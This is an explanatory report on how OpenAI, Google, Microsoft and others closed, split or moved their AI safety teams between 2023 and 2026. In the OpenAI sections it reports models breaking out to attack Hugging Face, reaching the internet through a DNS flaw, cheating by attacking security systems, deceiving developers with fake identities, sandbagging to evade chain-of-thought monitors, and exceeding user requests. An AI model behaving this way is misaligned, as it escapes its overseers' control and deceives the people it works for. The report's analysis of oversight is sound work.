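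When OpenAI dissolved the team, it let members look for other jobs in the company. Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work, so she left. She testified that about half of the team also left, according to a Business Insider report reproduced in Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. This is the only public figure for what happened to the members, and it is a much larger loss than the word "distributed" suggests. Campbell also told the jury that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without such work.

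According to Piedmont Exedra, she learned at the end of 2024 that both AGI Readiness and Superalignment would close. Either the reporter or the witness must have been mistaken, because OpenAI had disbanded Superalignment in May and Brundage had announced the end of AGI Readiness in October. The error does not affect her account of her own team.

During cross-examination, OpenAI's side used its questions to argue that the mission needs money. A lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous amounts of compute, such as OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial AI products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer fits the work of AGI Readiness much better than it fits technical safety research such as the Superalignment team's.

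Some of her other testimony also helped OpenAI. She said that xAI, Musk's AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. She had also signed the November 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return. She explained that she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The letter is therefore poor evidence that its signatories were content with how Altman ran the company.

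The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, allowed testimony about OpenAI's safety teams but kept the general dangers of AI out of the case. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to Ortutay's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). She would not let Stuart Russell, a Berkeley AI researcher and expert witness for Musk, discuss catastrophe or human extinction, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*. The legal question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by misusing what donors had given for a charitable purpose. Russell still listed discrimination, job losses and misinformation among AI's dangers, and Musk spoke of his "extreme concerns", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

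On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit, Fortune (2026) reported. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to DW, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises, so no court has decided whether Campbell was right that OpenAI moved away from its safety work. Her account remains one former employee's sworn testimony, which the other side had a chance to challenge.

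### Mission Alignment

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said she was leaving. Its leader, Achiam, had been a research scientist working mainly on AI safety. In a message quoted by Telangana Today, Altman wrote that Achiam would work across the company to "ensure that we get all pieces (and culture) right" so that OpenAI could succeed at its mission. The team had six or seven people. According to Data Phoenix, it helped explain OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, and tried to keep internal operations consistent with the mission.

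The Mission Alignment team's name has misled people about its job, which was to align the company with its mission, not to align AI models. Altman's description of the team doesn't mention training or testing models. In *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, Panda (2026) wrote that the team existed to keep OpenAI's models "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", and called its closure the second time OpenAI had disbanded a core safety unit, after Superalignment.

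OpenAI put John Schulman in charge of alignment research in May 2024, four months before Mission Alignment existed, so Mission Alignment did not take over from Superalignment. Panda's count leaves out AGI Readiness, the only group known to have passed projects to Mission Alignment. Mission Alignment is the third safety unit to close only if advisory teams are counted along with technical ones.

The job still matters, because a company that has promised to benefit humanity may well need someone to point out when it is failing to. Achiam did this publicly in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had worked on California's AI safety law, accused OpenAI of using its legal fight with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork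 while regulators were deciding on the company's restructuring. Achiam responded on X, in a personal capacity, that speaking up was "possibly a risk to my whole career" and that "this doesn't seem great". According to The Decoder, he also defended OpenAI's right to take part in debates over AI regulation.

It is striking that the head of the team responsible for OpenAI's mission thought he might be risking his career by making such a mild criticism. He may also have raised the matter inside the company, but outsiders cannot tell what his team says in private or whether anyone acts on it. This is the main difficulty in judging advisory teams, whereas technical teams publish results that other researchers can check.

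Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had closed the group in recent weeks and moved its seven employees to other teams. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and did not say where the staff had gone, according to Panda. No public evidence links the closure to Achiam's criticism four months earlier. He stayed on as chief futurist, a senior position, and in May he testified in OpenAI's defence while still its employee. Campbell testified for Musk's side. According to MLex, Achiam told the court that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety at a company-wide meeting, and he was one of several witnesses to dispute the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments.

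Achiam's job changed along with his title. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he wrote that he and the physicist Jason Pruet would study how the world will change in response to AI. His first paper in the role, written with Makanju and others, was about international security. This was close to the second of Brundage's two questions, the world's readiness. Achiam's description of the new role did not mention the first question, OpenAI's own conduct, which had been central to Mission Alignment's remit. A company can thus keep an adviser in a public role while dropping the part of the job that concerned the company itself.

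Achiam held the post for about six months. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed him among several departures, including those of the heads of ethics and safety. OpenAI was reorganising its safety and research staff at the time. Axios attributed the wider turnover mainly to a change of strategy before an expected stock market listing, but gave no specific reason for Achiam's exit.

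### A new team on an old subject

Less than a week after that report, OpenAI introduced another small team that would not train models. Ball (2026) wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that the Strategic Futures team would study how to preserve individual rights as AI transforms society. The team regards concentration of power as the most serious long-term risk, because a government with automated police and tax revenue from data centres might no longer need its citizens' cooperation. Campbell had described a similar worry about companies as a particular concern of AGI Readiness, the team OpenAI had closed 22 months earlier. OpenAI evidently still thought the subject worth funding, but Brundage, Campbell and Achiam had all left by then.

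The new team publishes on a blog whose posts generally give their authors' views, not OpenAI's positions. This could ease the problem that Brundage described, since OpenAI can allow a post without agreeing with it. Ball did not say whether anyone at OpenAI reviews the posts before publication.

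## OpenAI's Preparedness team and the merger of safety into research, 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested new models for abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Unlike AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, which could only advise, the team ran tests that fed into a written policy that can oblige the company to hold a model back. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed the team, which OpenAI denied. The same month OpenAI slowed work on its next major model for safety reasons, and in September it cancelled the release of another. Those decisions are evidence against reading the reported closure as proof that the company had grown less cautious.

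### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published the policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It covers abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up the creation of better AI), and its key capability levels are High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

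The stricter rule makes sense because a very capable model can do damage before any customer uses it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. Such a model might well be able to break out of the computers its developers test it on.

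The Preparedness team's job was to find out what a model could do and to design ways of containing it. The team could not stop a release by itself, and neither can the Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations OpenAI's leaders may reject. Closing the team would leave every formal approval step in place, but the people taking those steps might have worse information. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because a poor test that finds nothing looks much like a thorough test of a harmless model.

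### The reorganisation

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run its Preparedness team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, who joined OpenAI in 2021, had been its head of safety systems since 2024. His work included the Preparedness tests and model alignment.

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that news of Heidecke's exit came out on Friday 10 July. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement.

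By then, OpenAI was investigating a serious incident. On 5 July, its staff had begun treating an outage on an internal service as a security breach. Models had used the service in a breakout in which they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breakout on 21 July. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives this chronology. Nobody has publicly linked the attack to the merger, which OpenAI may well have planned earlier.

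Jain must therefore take any objection to a model first to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. An executive in charge of both may get chips and engineers for safety work more easily than a separate safety chief would. But in the structure Chen described, no executive of Glaese's rank was responsible only for safety.

At the end of July, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI closed the Preparedness team and split its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Different people became responsible for biological risk and cyber risk. Scandinaro stayed at the company to study the implications of AI that improves itself.

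### What OpenAI disputes

On 18 August, after TNW had repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment, an OpenAI spokesperson told the site, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. TNW pointed out that this matches the division of work the Financial Times had described. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

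In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, and there is no sign that anyone lost a job. The accounts differ on whether several leaders with a shared boss still make up a team. If a dedicated team is one with its own head and budget, OpenAI's reply does little to show that Preparedness still is one. The spokesperson mentioned no head of Preparedness between the subject leaders and Jain, and Scandinaro had moved to other work. Scandinaro may be the self-improvement leader in OpenAI's statement, in which case the former head of the whole team now runs one of its three subjects. OpenAI seems to have kept the work and most of the people but removed the post responsible for all of it.

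That post was useful because dangers can combine. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and AI research might be more dangerous than separate tests would suggest, so somebody has to look at the results together. Jain can do this, but also runs the rest of safety systems. TNW gave the opposing case too, that specialists who sit beside the engineers may get problems fixed faster than a central group whose warnings nobody acts on.

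Jan Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favor of shiny products, a criticism similar to the one he made when he resigned in 2024. He no longer worked there when the company made its 2026 decisions.

### Listing plans and cost-cutting

OpenAI described the change as streamlining, and it came as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* put the potential value of the listing at $1 trillion. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and OpenAI had shut down Sora, its video generation app. The change could be read as part of an effort to improve OpenAI's finances for investors, with the study of catastrophic risk treated as another distraction.

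Cost-cutting is the weaker part of this explanation. If nobody lost a job, OpenAI saved little on salaries. It could have saved compute, but neither side has said how much the team had before or after the change. OpenAI was also spending heavily on safety measures elsewhere that month.

OpenAI more likely wanted fewer separate teams and a simpler chain of command. The listing and the turnover among executives may both have encouraged this. Twelve executives had left that year, according to a Business Insider count cited by TNW. Brockman presented the changes as a shift in corporate focus, but in the passage Axios quoted he was talking about the head of sales. With Heidecke gone and an interim head in place, OpenAI would have had to rearrange its safety staff even without the listing.

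A planned listing can also push a company towards caution. An attack by its own models on another company exposes it to lawsuits and awkward questions from investors, and a public pause may reassure some of them. However, Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The evidence linking the listing to the closure is only suggestive, consisting of the timing and OpenAI's own word "streamlining".

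### The August slowdown

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its staff had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

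OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August, the day it denied closing the team. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and feedback, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reported a shift of resources towards safety.

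The model mainly responsible for the July attack was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The Preparedness Framework's rule on safeguards during development starts at Critical, so it probably did not cover the research model. The two-week pause was a response to the attack and went further than that rule required. OpenAI also admitted that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

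OpenAI said only that its two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident, so the pause may have begun in July, while the team still existed by all accounts. The order of events TNW stressed, with the team gone in July and the pause following in August, is therefore less certain than it looks.

Under the new measures, OpenAI required automated monitors on all reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that the monitors used about 20% as much compute as the models used to produce the outputs being monitored.

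This 20% is a share of whatever activity OpenAI monitors, whereas the 20% in the 2023 pledge was a share of a fixed total. It is also used to guard models, not for research on how to align them, which was the purpose of the earlier pledge. The monitoring arrangement is sturdier in one way, because its compute grows roughly in proportion to the monitored activity without a safety manager having to ask for more each quarter. OpenAI can still weaken the rule or reduce the compute its monitors use.

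OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments before other research, so that this work could resume sooner. The Superalignment team's researchers, by contrast, had reportedly worked mostly on the company's oldest cluster. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI accepted these delays a few days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. OpenAI risked losing customers to a competitor that kept going.

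### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so. It also judged the safeguards good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). That judgement came 25 days after the first public warning, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale the same month.

Much of the testing behind the rating was the work the Preparedness team had existed to do. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so its staff built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a well-defended browser, and it produced an attack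 that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI could still find a dangerous ability and publish the result after July, whoever did the work and whatever the company calls them.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI was right to call the safeguards sufficient. After the Hugging Face attack, it designed a test that gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

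On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published results that fit poorly with that description. In its simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, for instance by inventing fake identities to deceive software developers. Jackson reported that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but the institute's Robert Kirk was still concerned because the model was unsure and attacked even targets it had described as real. The results may differ because OpenAI modelled its test on an attack it already knew about, while the institute was looking for other behaviour.

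OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported, citing OpenAI's safety overview, that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In tests designed to evade monitoring, the model sometimes escaped detection by deliberately performing badly. OpenAI said it had added other protections, including an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. Still, OpenAI released its first Critical model when one of its main safeguards had become less reliable, and it decided for itself which protections were sufficient while having a commercial interest in the release.

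### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a model in training reached the internet again. While working on a search task, it sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured DNS service, the system that matches internet names to addresses. Monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the run, according to a 日本時事新聞 report based on OpenAI's account. Under the August rules, staff who receive the most urgent kind of alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this was such an alert, they were about two hours late.

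OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. The monitoring had worked better than the human response to it, so the company later set up a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

During that pause, on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond users' requests without checking with them, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

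Canceling GPT-6.1 hurt OpenAI in the short term. The news came out the day before DevDay, its event for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement, particularly on tasks it would carry out without human help. An executive who cared only about that month's headlines would have been tempted to release it.

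But OpenAI gave up less than the word "scrapped" implies. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so OpenAI still had a new flagship to offer, and it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. Deception is also a commercial problem, because a business that lets a model work alone on its files will not want one that lies about what it has done. OpenAI could have made the same decision on product quality alone, so shelving the model is weaker evidence of its priorities than holding back a model that customers would have wanted.

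OpenAI has also not explained whether it shelved GPT-6.1 under the Preparedness Framework or under a separate alignment standard. The framework's levels are based on what a model can do, while GPT-6.1 failed because of how it behaved. Behaviour does matter for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI counts a model's own unauthorised actions as one of the ways it could cause severe cyber harm. If the standard was separate, the decision would show that Jain's staff had influence over releases, but it would be poor evidence about the Preparedness work.

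### How much the decisions prove

A safety team's influence can outlast the team. The Astra evaluations in early August came about a week after the reported closure, so staff must have relied largely on existing methods, expertise and rules. If splitting up the team does harm, it will appear later, when tests become outdated or nobody puts together warnings about combined risks. The August slowdown is good evidence that the Preparedness system worked, but much weaker evidence that it will keep working without a head.

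OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. Its models had just attacked another company, House Democrats had written to demand answers, and Britain's regulator was monitoring the problem. A company may be careful for months after such an incident and then relax. TNW noted in August that OpenAI had not said who decided on the slowdown, so outsiders don't know whether the safety staff pushed for it or the executives would have ordered it anyway.

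However, the closure alone is weak evidence of declining caution, because the formal checks stayed in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research in closed environments, use by employees and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. Any employee can propose publishing an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

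This turns some of what OpenAI did in August and September into stated policy, which is more than it had in July. Most of it remains voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current law, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* said the company would continue to "evolve" the older policy. On the day the shelving became public, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it treated full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

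Jackson gave OpenAI credit for scrapping GPT-6.1 but found it "incredibly worrying" that the choice belonged to the company. He noted that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had seemingly waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He also argued that even if OpenAI kept behaving well, its competitors might not. His objection would still apply if the Preparedness team had kept its leader and its name, because that team never had the power to overrule the executives either.

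TNW suggested watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause or someone else discovers it. OpenAI told Axios about the August slowdown. The Wall Street Journal first reported the shelving in September, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day.

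## Google's safety and responsibility teams

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety staff under the executive in charge of research. Seven weeks later, news came out that Google, by contrast, was moving its AI Responsibility team out of Google DeepMind, which builds its models, and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team has about 90 people and tests Google's models for dangerous abilities. Google said the team would keep its staff and its compute. Team members worried about how much access they would still have to new models, and whether anyone would listen if they found a problem.

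### The move into global affairs

Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the story in late August after reviewing the internal email announcing the move, according to a summary of her article, Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Google planned the move for early September as part of a wider reorganisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Much of the other coverage repeats Woo's article and adds little independent confirmation, but Google defended the decision and did not deny it, so the basic facts are not in doubt.

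The team tests Gemini, Google's family of AI models, for abilities that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how people use chatbots and how chatbots affect them psychologically. Its head, Helen King, was a vice president of Google DeepMind, so before the move the team reported up through the lab. It now reports up through global affairs. King and the people who build Gemini probably share no boss below Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

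Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. DIGITIMES also reported internal concerns that the team would become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. According to Shopifreaks, Google rejected some members' requests to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind. These requests are better evidence of worry than complaints are, because people complain about most reorganisations but do not usually try to change jobs over them.

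Google's explanation was that its responsibility teams would have more influence over the safety of its models and products if they worked more closely together. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian report that draws on Quartz, King also assured the team that it would keep its direction, headcount, computing infrastructure and access to DeepMind, and would still have support for publishing its research.

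These assurances address most of the staff's complaints, though not the one about independence, but they are vague. "Access to DeepMind" could mean seeing every new version of Gemini as soon as it exists, or getting a nearly finished one a week before launch. OpenAI's 20% pledge was similarly vague. The reports came out before the move took effect, so they cover what staff feared and what King promised, but not how the arrangement has worked since.

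### Who runs the lab, and which teams stayed

Google DeepMind had changed leaders three weeks before the story broke. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), published on 5 August, announced that Demis Hassabis, the lab's co-founder, would step down as chief executive. He became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, now leads it as a senior vice president and reports to Pichai. According to a memo quoted by 9to5Google (2026), he oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left to start a company with three colleagues.

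It is debatable how much this changed. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, an engineer told Nolan (2026) that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Some staff saw the loss of the chief executive's title as a loss of independence from Google. The company disputed this and said the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

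The new chief took over after Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and Pichai told staff "We have to accelerate all this work", according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google did not attribute the change of leader to the delays, and nothing public connects either the delays or the change to the responsibility team's move. An engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to underperformance with "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". Such a reorganisation can affect safety staff even if it is not aimed at them.

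DeepMind's technical safety researchers appear to have stayed in the lab. They include the AGI Safety & Alignment team, which Rohin Shah leads according to *AGI Safety & Alignment Team Lead*, a profile by the research organisation FAR.AI. The coverage names only AI Responsibility as moving and mentions research groups that remained. Shah's team is a research group, so it was most likely one of them, though Google has not said so explicitly.

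Google may have separated its testers from its alignment researchers, though each group needs the other. A weapons test proves little if a model can recognise it and perform badly on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's tests. Alignment researchers study this behaviour. The two groups could still work together, but across a departmental boundary.

On 16 September the company launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum where Google, DeepMind and outside researchers can discuss the largest questions about AGI. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reports that the institute aims to make complex research accessible to the public. That may be useful, but it does not replace a team that tests models before they go on sale.

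### Earlier departures and reorganisations

Google's best-known conflict with its own safety staff was over a paper on the harms of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the company's Ethical AI team, co-wrote it in 2020. Managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying, and in December 2020 Google announced that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says the company fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 and accused her of moving files out of the company. She had been looking for evidence of how it had treated Gebru.

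The Ethical AI team survived, but both its leaders were gone within three months, and the dispute had nothing to do with budgets or chips. Google later began to require extra approval for publishing AI research. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that some employees feared managers could use the rule to bury papers like that one. Those fears made King's assurance about publishing in 2026 valuable.

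In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014, with Brain, the AI team in its own research division. Fortune (2023) reported that Hassabis took charge of the combined lab and Dean left management to become chief scientist. Pichai expected the merger to speed up the company's progress, and Google also presented it as a way to build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". The merger put DeepMind's safety researchers in the same organisation as the people who would build Google's main models. Google's Responsible AI teams stayed in the research division.

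Google rearranged these groups several times in early 2024. In January it split up Responsible Innovation, a team of about 30 that reviewed projects against the company's AI Principles and had done more than 500 reviews in the previous year, according to BTW Media. The team had lost its leader, Jen Gennai. Google moved 90% of the staff, about 27 people, to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services. Apparently nobody lost a job, but some employees did not know who would now do the reviews, and a company spokesman declined to say, according to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Responsible Innovation and trust and safety were both in global affairs, which AI Responsibility was to join in 2026.

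DeepMind also formed an AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor. It combined the existing Scalable Alignment group with a new AGI safety team, according to Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*. It was also meant to work on more immediate problems, such as bad medical advice.

In April 2024, Google moved the Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* said the move would put them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". In 2026, the company justified moving AI Responsibility the other way by saying that responsibility teams should be closer to each other. Both reasons are sensible, and no company can put every team close to every other. But Google builds models faster than it did in 2024, which makes the first reason stronger, and its 2026 explanation does not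 address that reason.

The company also changed the rules its reviewers applied. In February 2025, it removed from its AI Principles a commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. A reviewer who checks projects against a list of principles loses the grounds for an objection when the company deletes the relevant principle, even if the reviewer's job and manager stay the same.

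### What testers need before a release

Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026, promised to release it in June, and was still testing it on 10 August. It is not public who inside Google saw which version, or when, but a team checking the model for weapons-related abilities would have depended on its developers at every stage.

Google's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. Starting during training, the company runs early warning evaluations, which are meant to detect that a model is approaching one of these levels while it is still some way short. Google calls that distance its safety buffer in a report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

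The buffer only works if testers see new versions often enough. Suppose Google considers a score of 80 on a biology test dangerous and sets the alarm at 60, and the model gains 10 points a month. A team that tests a new version every month might see 55 and then 65, which leaves a month and a half before the model reaches 80. If the same team tested a new version only every three months, it might see 55 and then 85, and would learn of the danger after the model had passed 80.

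For the main tests, the team needs a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to. It also needs the developers' help to connect the model to search and other tools, because the model would look weaker than it is without them. A tester who works among the developers hears that last week's version had a bug, or that the next one will be much better at chemistry. Formal handovers tend to leave out such details, which is probably much of what the staff meant by a narrower view.

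If the team finds a problem, the developers have to retrain the model or add filters, and the team must then test the changed version. Suppose the developers finish a model 28 days before its launch date and the weapons tests take 21 days. If the testers get the model at once, they have a week left after the tests to report a problem, wait for a fix and check it. If they have to wait ten days for a request that crosses two departments, they have only 18 days, three fewer than the tests need. The team then has to drop some tests or ask for a delay, even though it has as many people and chips as before.

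The work on psychological effects continues after the release. Studying whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier requires knowing how people use it, often over months, and the teams behind the Gemini app hold that information. Those teams report to Kavukcuoglu, who therefore controls nearly everything the responsibility team needs to do its job, even though that team no longer reports to him.

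### Who hears a warning

This arguably makes the testers more independent. Inside DeepMind, King would have had to persuade managers whose model was already months late to delay it again. In global affairs, she can take a warning to executives who have no launch date to meet. Those executives deal with governments, so they have reason to fear the company hiding a danger it knew about. They may also find it easier to go to Pichai than a vice president inside the lab would.

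The same executives are supposed to persuade governments to treat Google leniently, so evidence that Gemini could help someone make a weapon would be awkward for them too. They would want the developers to fix the model, but they might also want the report softened or withheld. Global affairs has to ask for the fix, which the lab's leaders could order themselves.

In 2023, Google asked employees to test Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, before the launch. Testers called it "worse than useless" and "a pathological liar", and some staff begged the company to wait. According to Gizmodo's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Google's leaders, including Gennai, overruled team members who wanted to hold Bard back. Gennai's Responsible Innovation team was part of global affairs. Google released Bard even though the testers' warning had reached Gennai, its head of AI ethics. Bard's main fault was making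 things up, so this is only a rough guide to how the company would treat a warning about weapons.

Working inside the lab does not guarantee a hearing either. Alex Turner spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team and resigned in June 2026 over a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. He had argued against the deal inside the company for months and tried to win over Dean, the lab's chief scientist, but did not change the decision. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that senior managers insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon, and that the company never evaluated a framework he had proposed. This is only his side of the story, and a military contract is a different matter from a test result.

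In May, some of DeepMind's London staff began trying to form the first union at a frontier lab, seeking a channel that does not run through their managers. The Pentagon deal added to earlier grievances and prompted the effort. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. The two sides have disagreed about which employees the union would cover. A union could protect a safety researcher who speaks up, but it would not normally have a say in when a model is ready.

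## Safety and responsibility teams at Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft and Meta had been selling software and advertising for years before they built chatbots, and they hired ethics staff to find problems in their products. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative to OpenAI, but for most of 2025 the company reportedly had only two or three people working to prevent the worst misuse of its models. All three companies cut or lost safety staff while racing to sell AI products.

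The three companies' teams did not all address the same danger. The Microsoft and Meta teams worked to prevent unfair or harmful products. That is a different problem from catastrophic misuse, such as a user building a weapon with a model's help, and from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes. Only xAI's small team is known to have worked on catastrophic misuse.

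### Microsoft's ethics and society team

On 6 March 2023 Microsoft told the last members of its ethics and society team over Zoom that it was closing the team. The team belonged to the company's Cognition group, which researches and builds AI services, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*. Schiffer and Newton (2023) broke the story in the newsletter Platformer with *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, and most other accounts rely on their reporting.

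The team's job was to make sure that product designers followed Microsoft's AI principles. A separate group, the Office of Responsible AI, writes those principles and the rules that go with them. A principle that AI systems should treat people fairly, for example, would not specify which data a tool that sorts job applications should leave out, or what it should show rejected applicants. Somebody has to work that out for each product, and current and former employees told Schiffer and Newton that after the closure Microsoft had no dedicated team to do it.

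In 2020 Microsoft's ethical AI team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven, according to 80 Level's *Microsoft has reportedly laid off the entire ethical AI team*. Microsoft moved most of the others to different jobs. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president for AI, assured those who remained that the team was "evolving". Five months later Microsoft laid them off. The team had therefore lost more than three-quarters of its members before any layoffs, and Platformer's story came out only after them.

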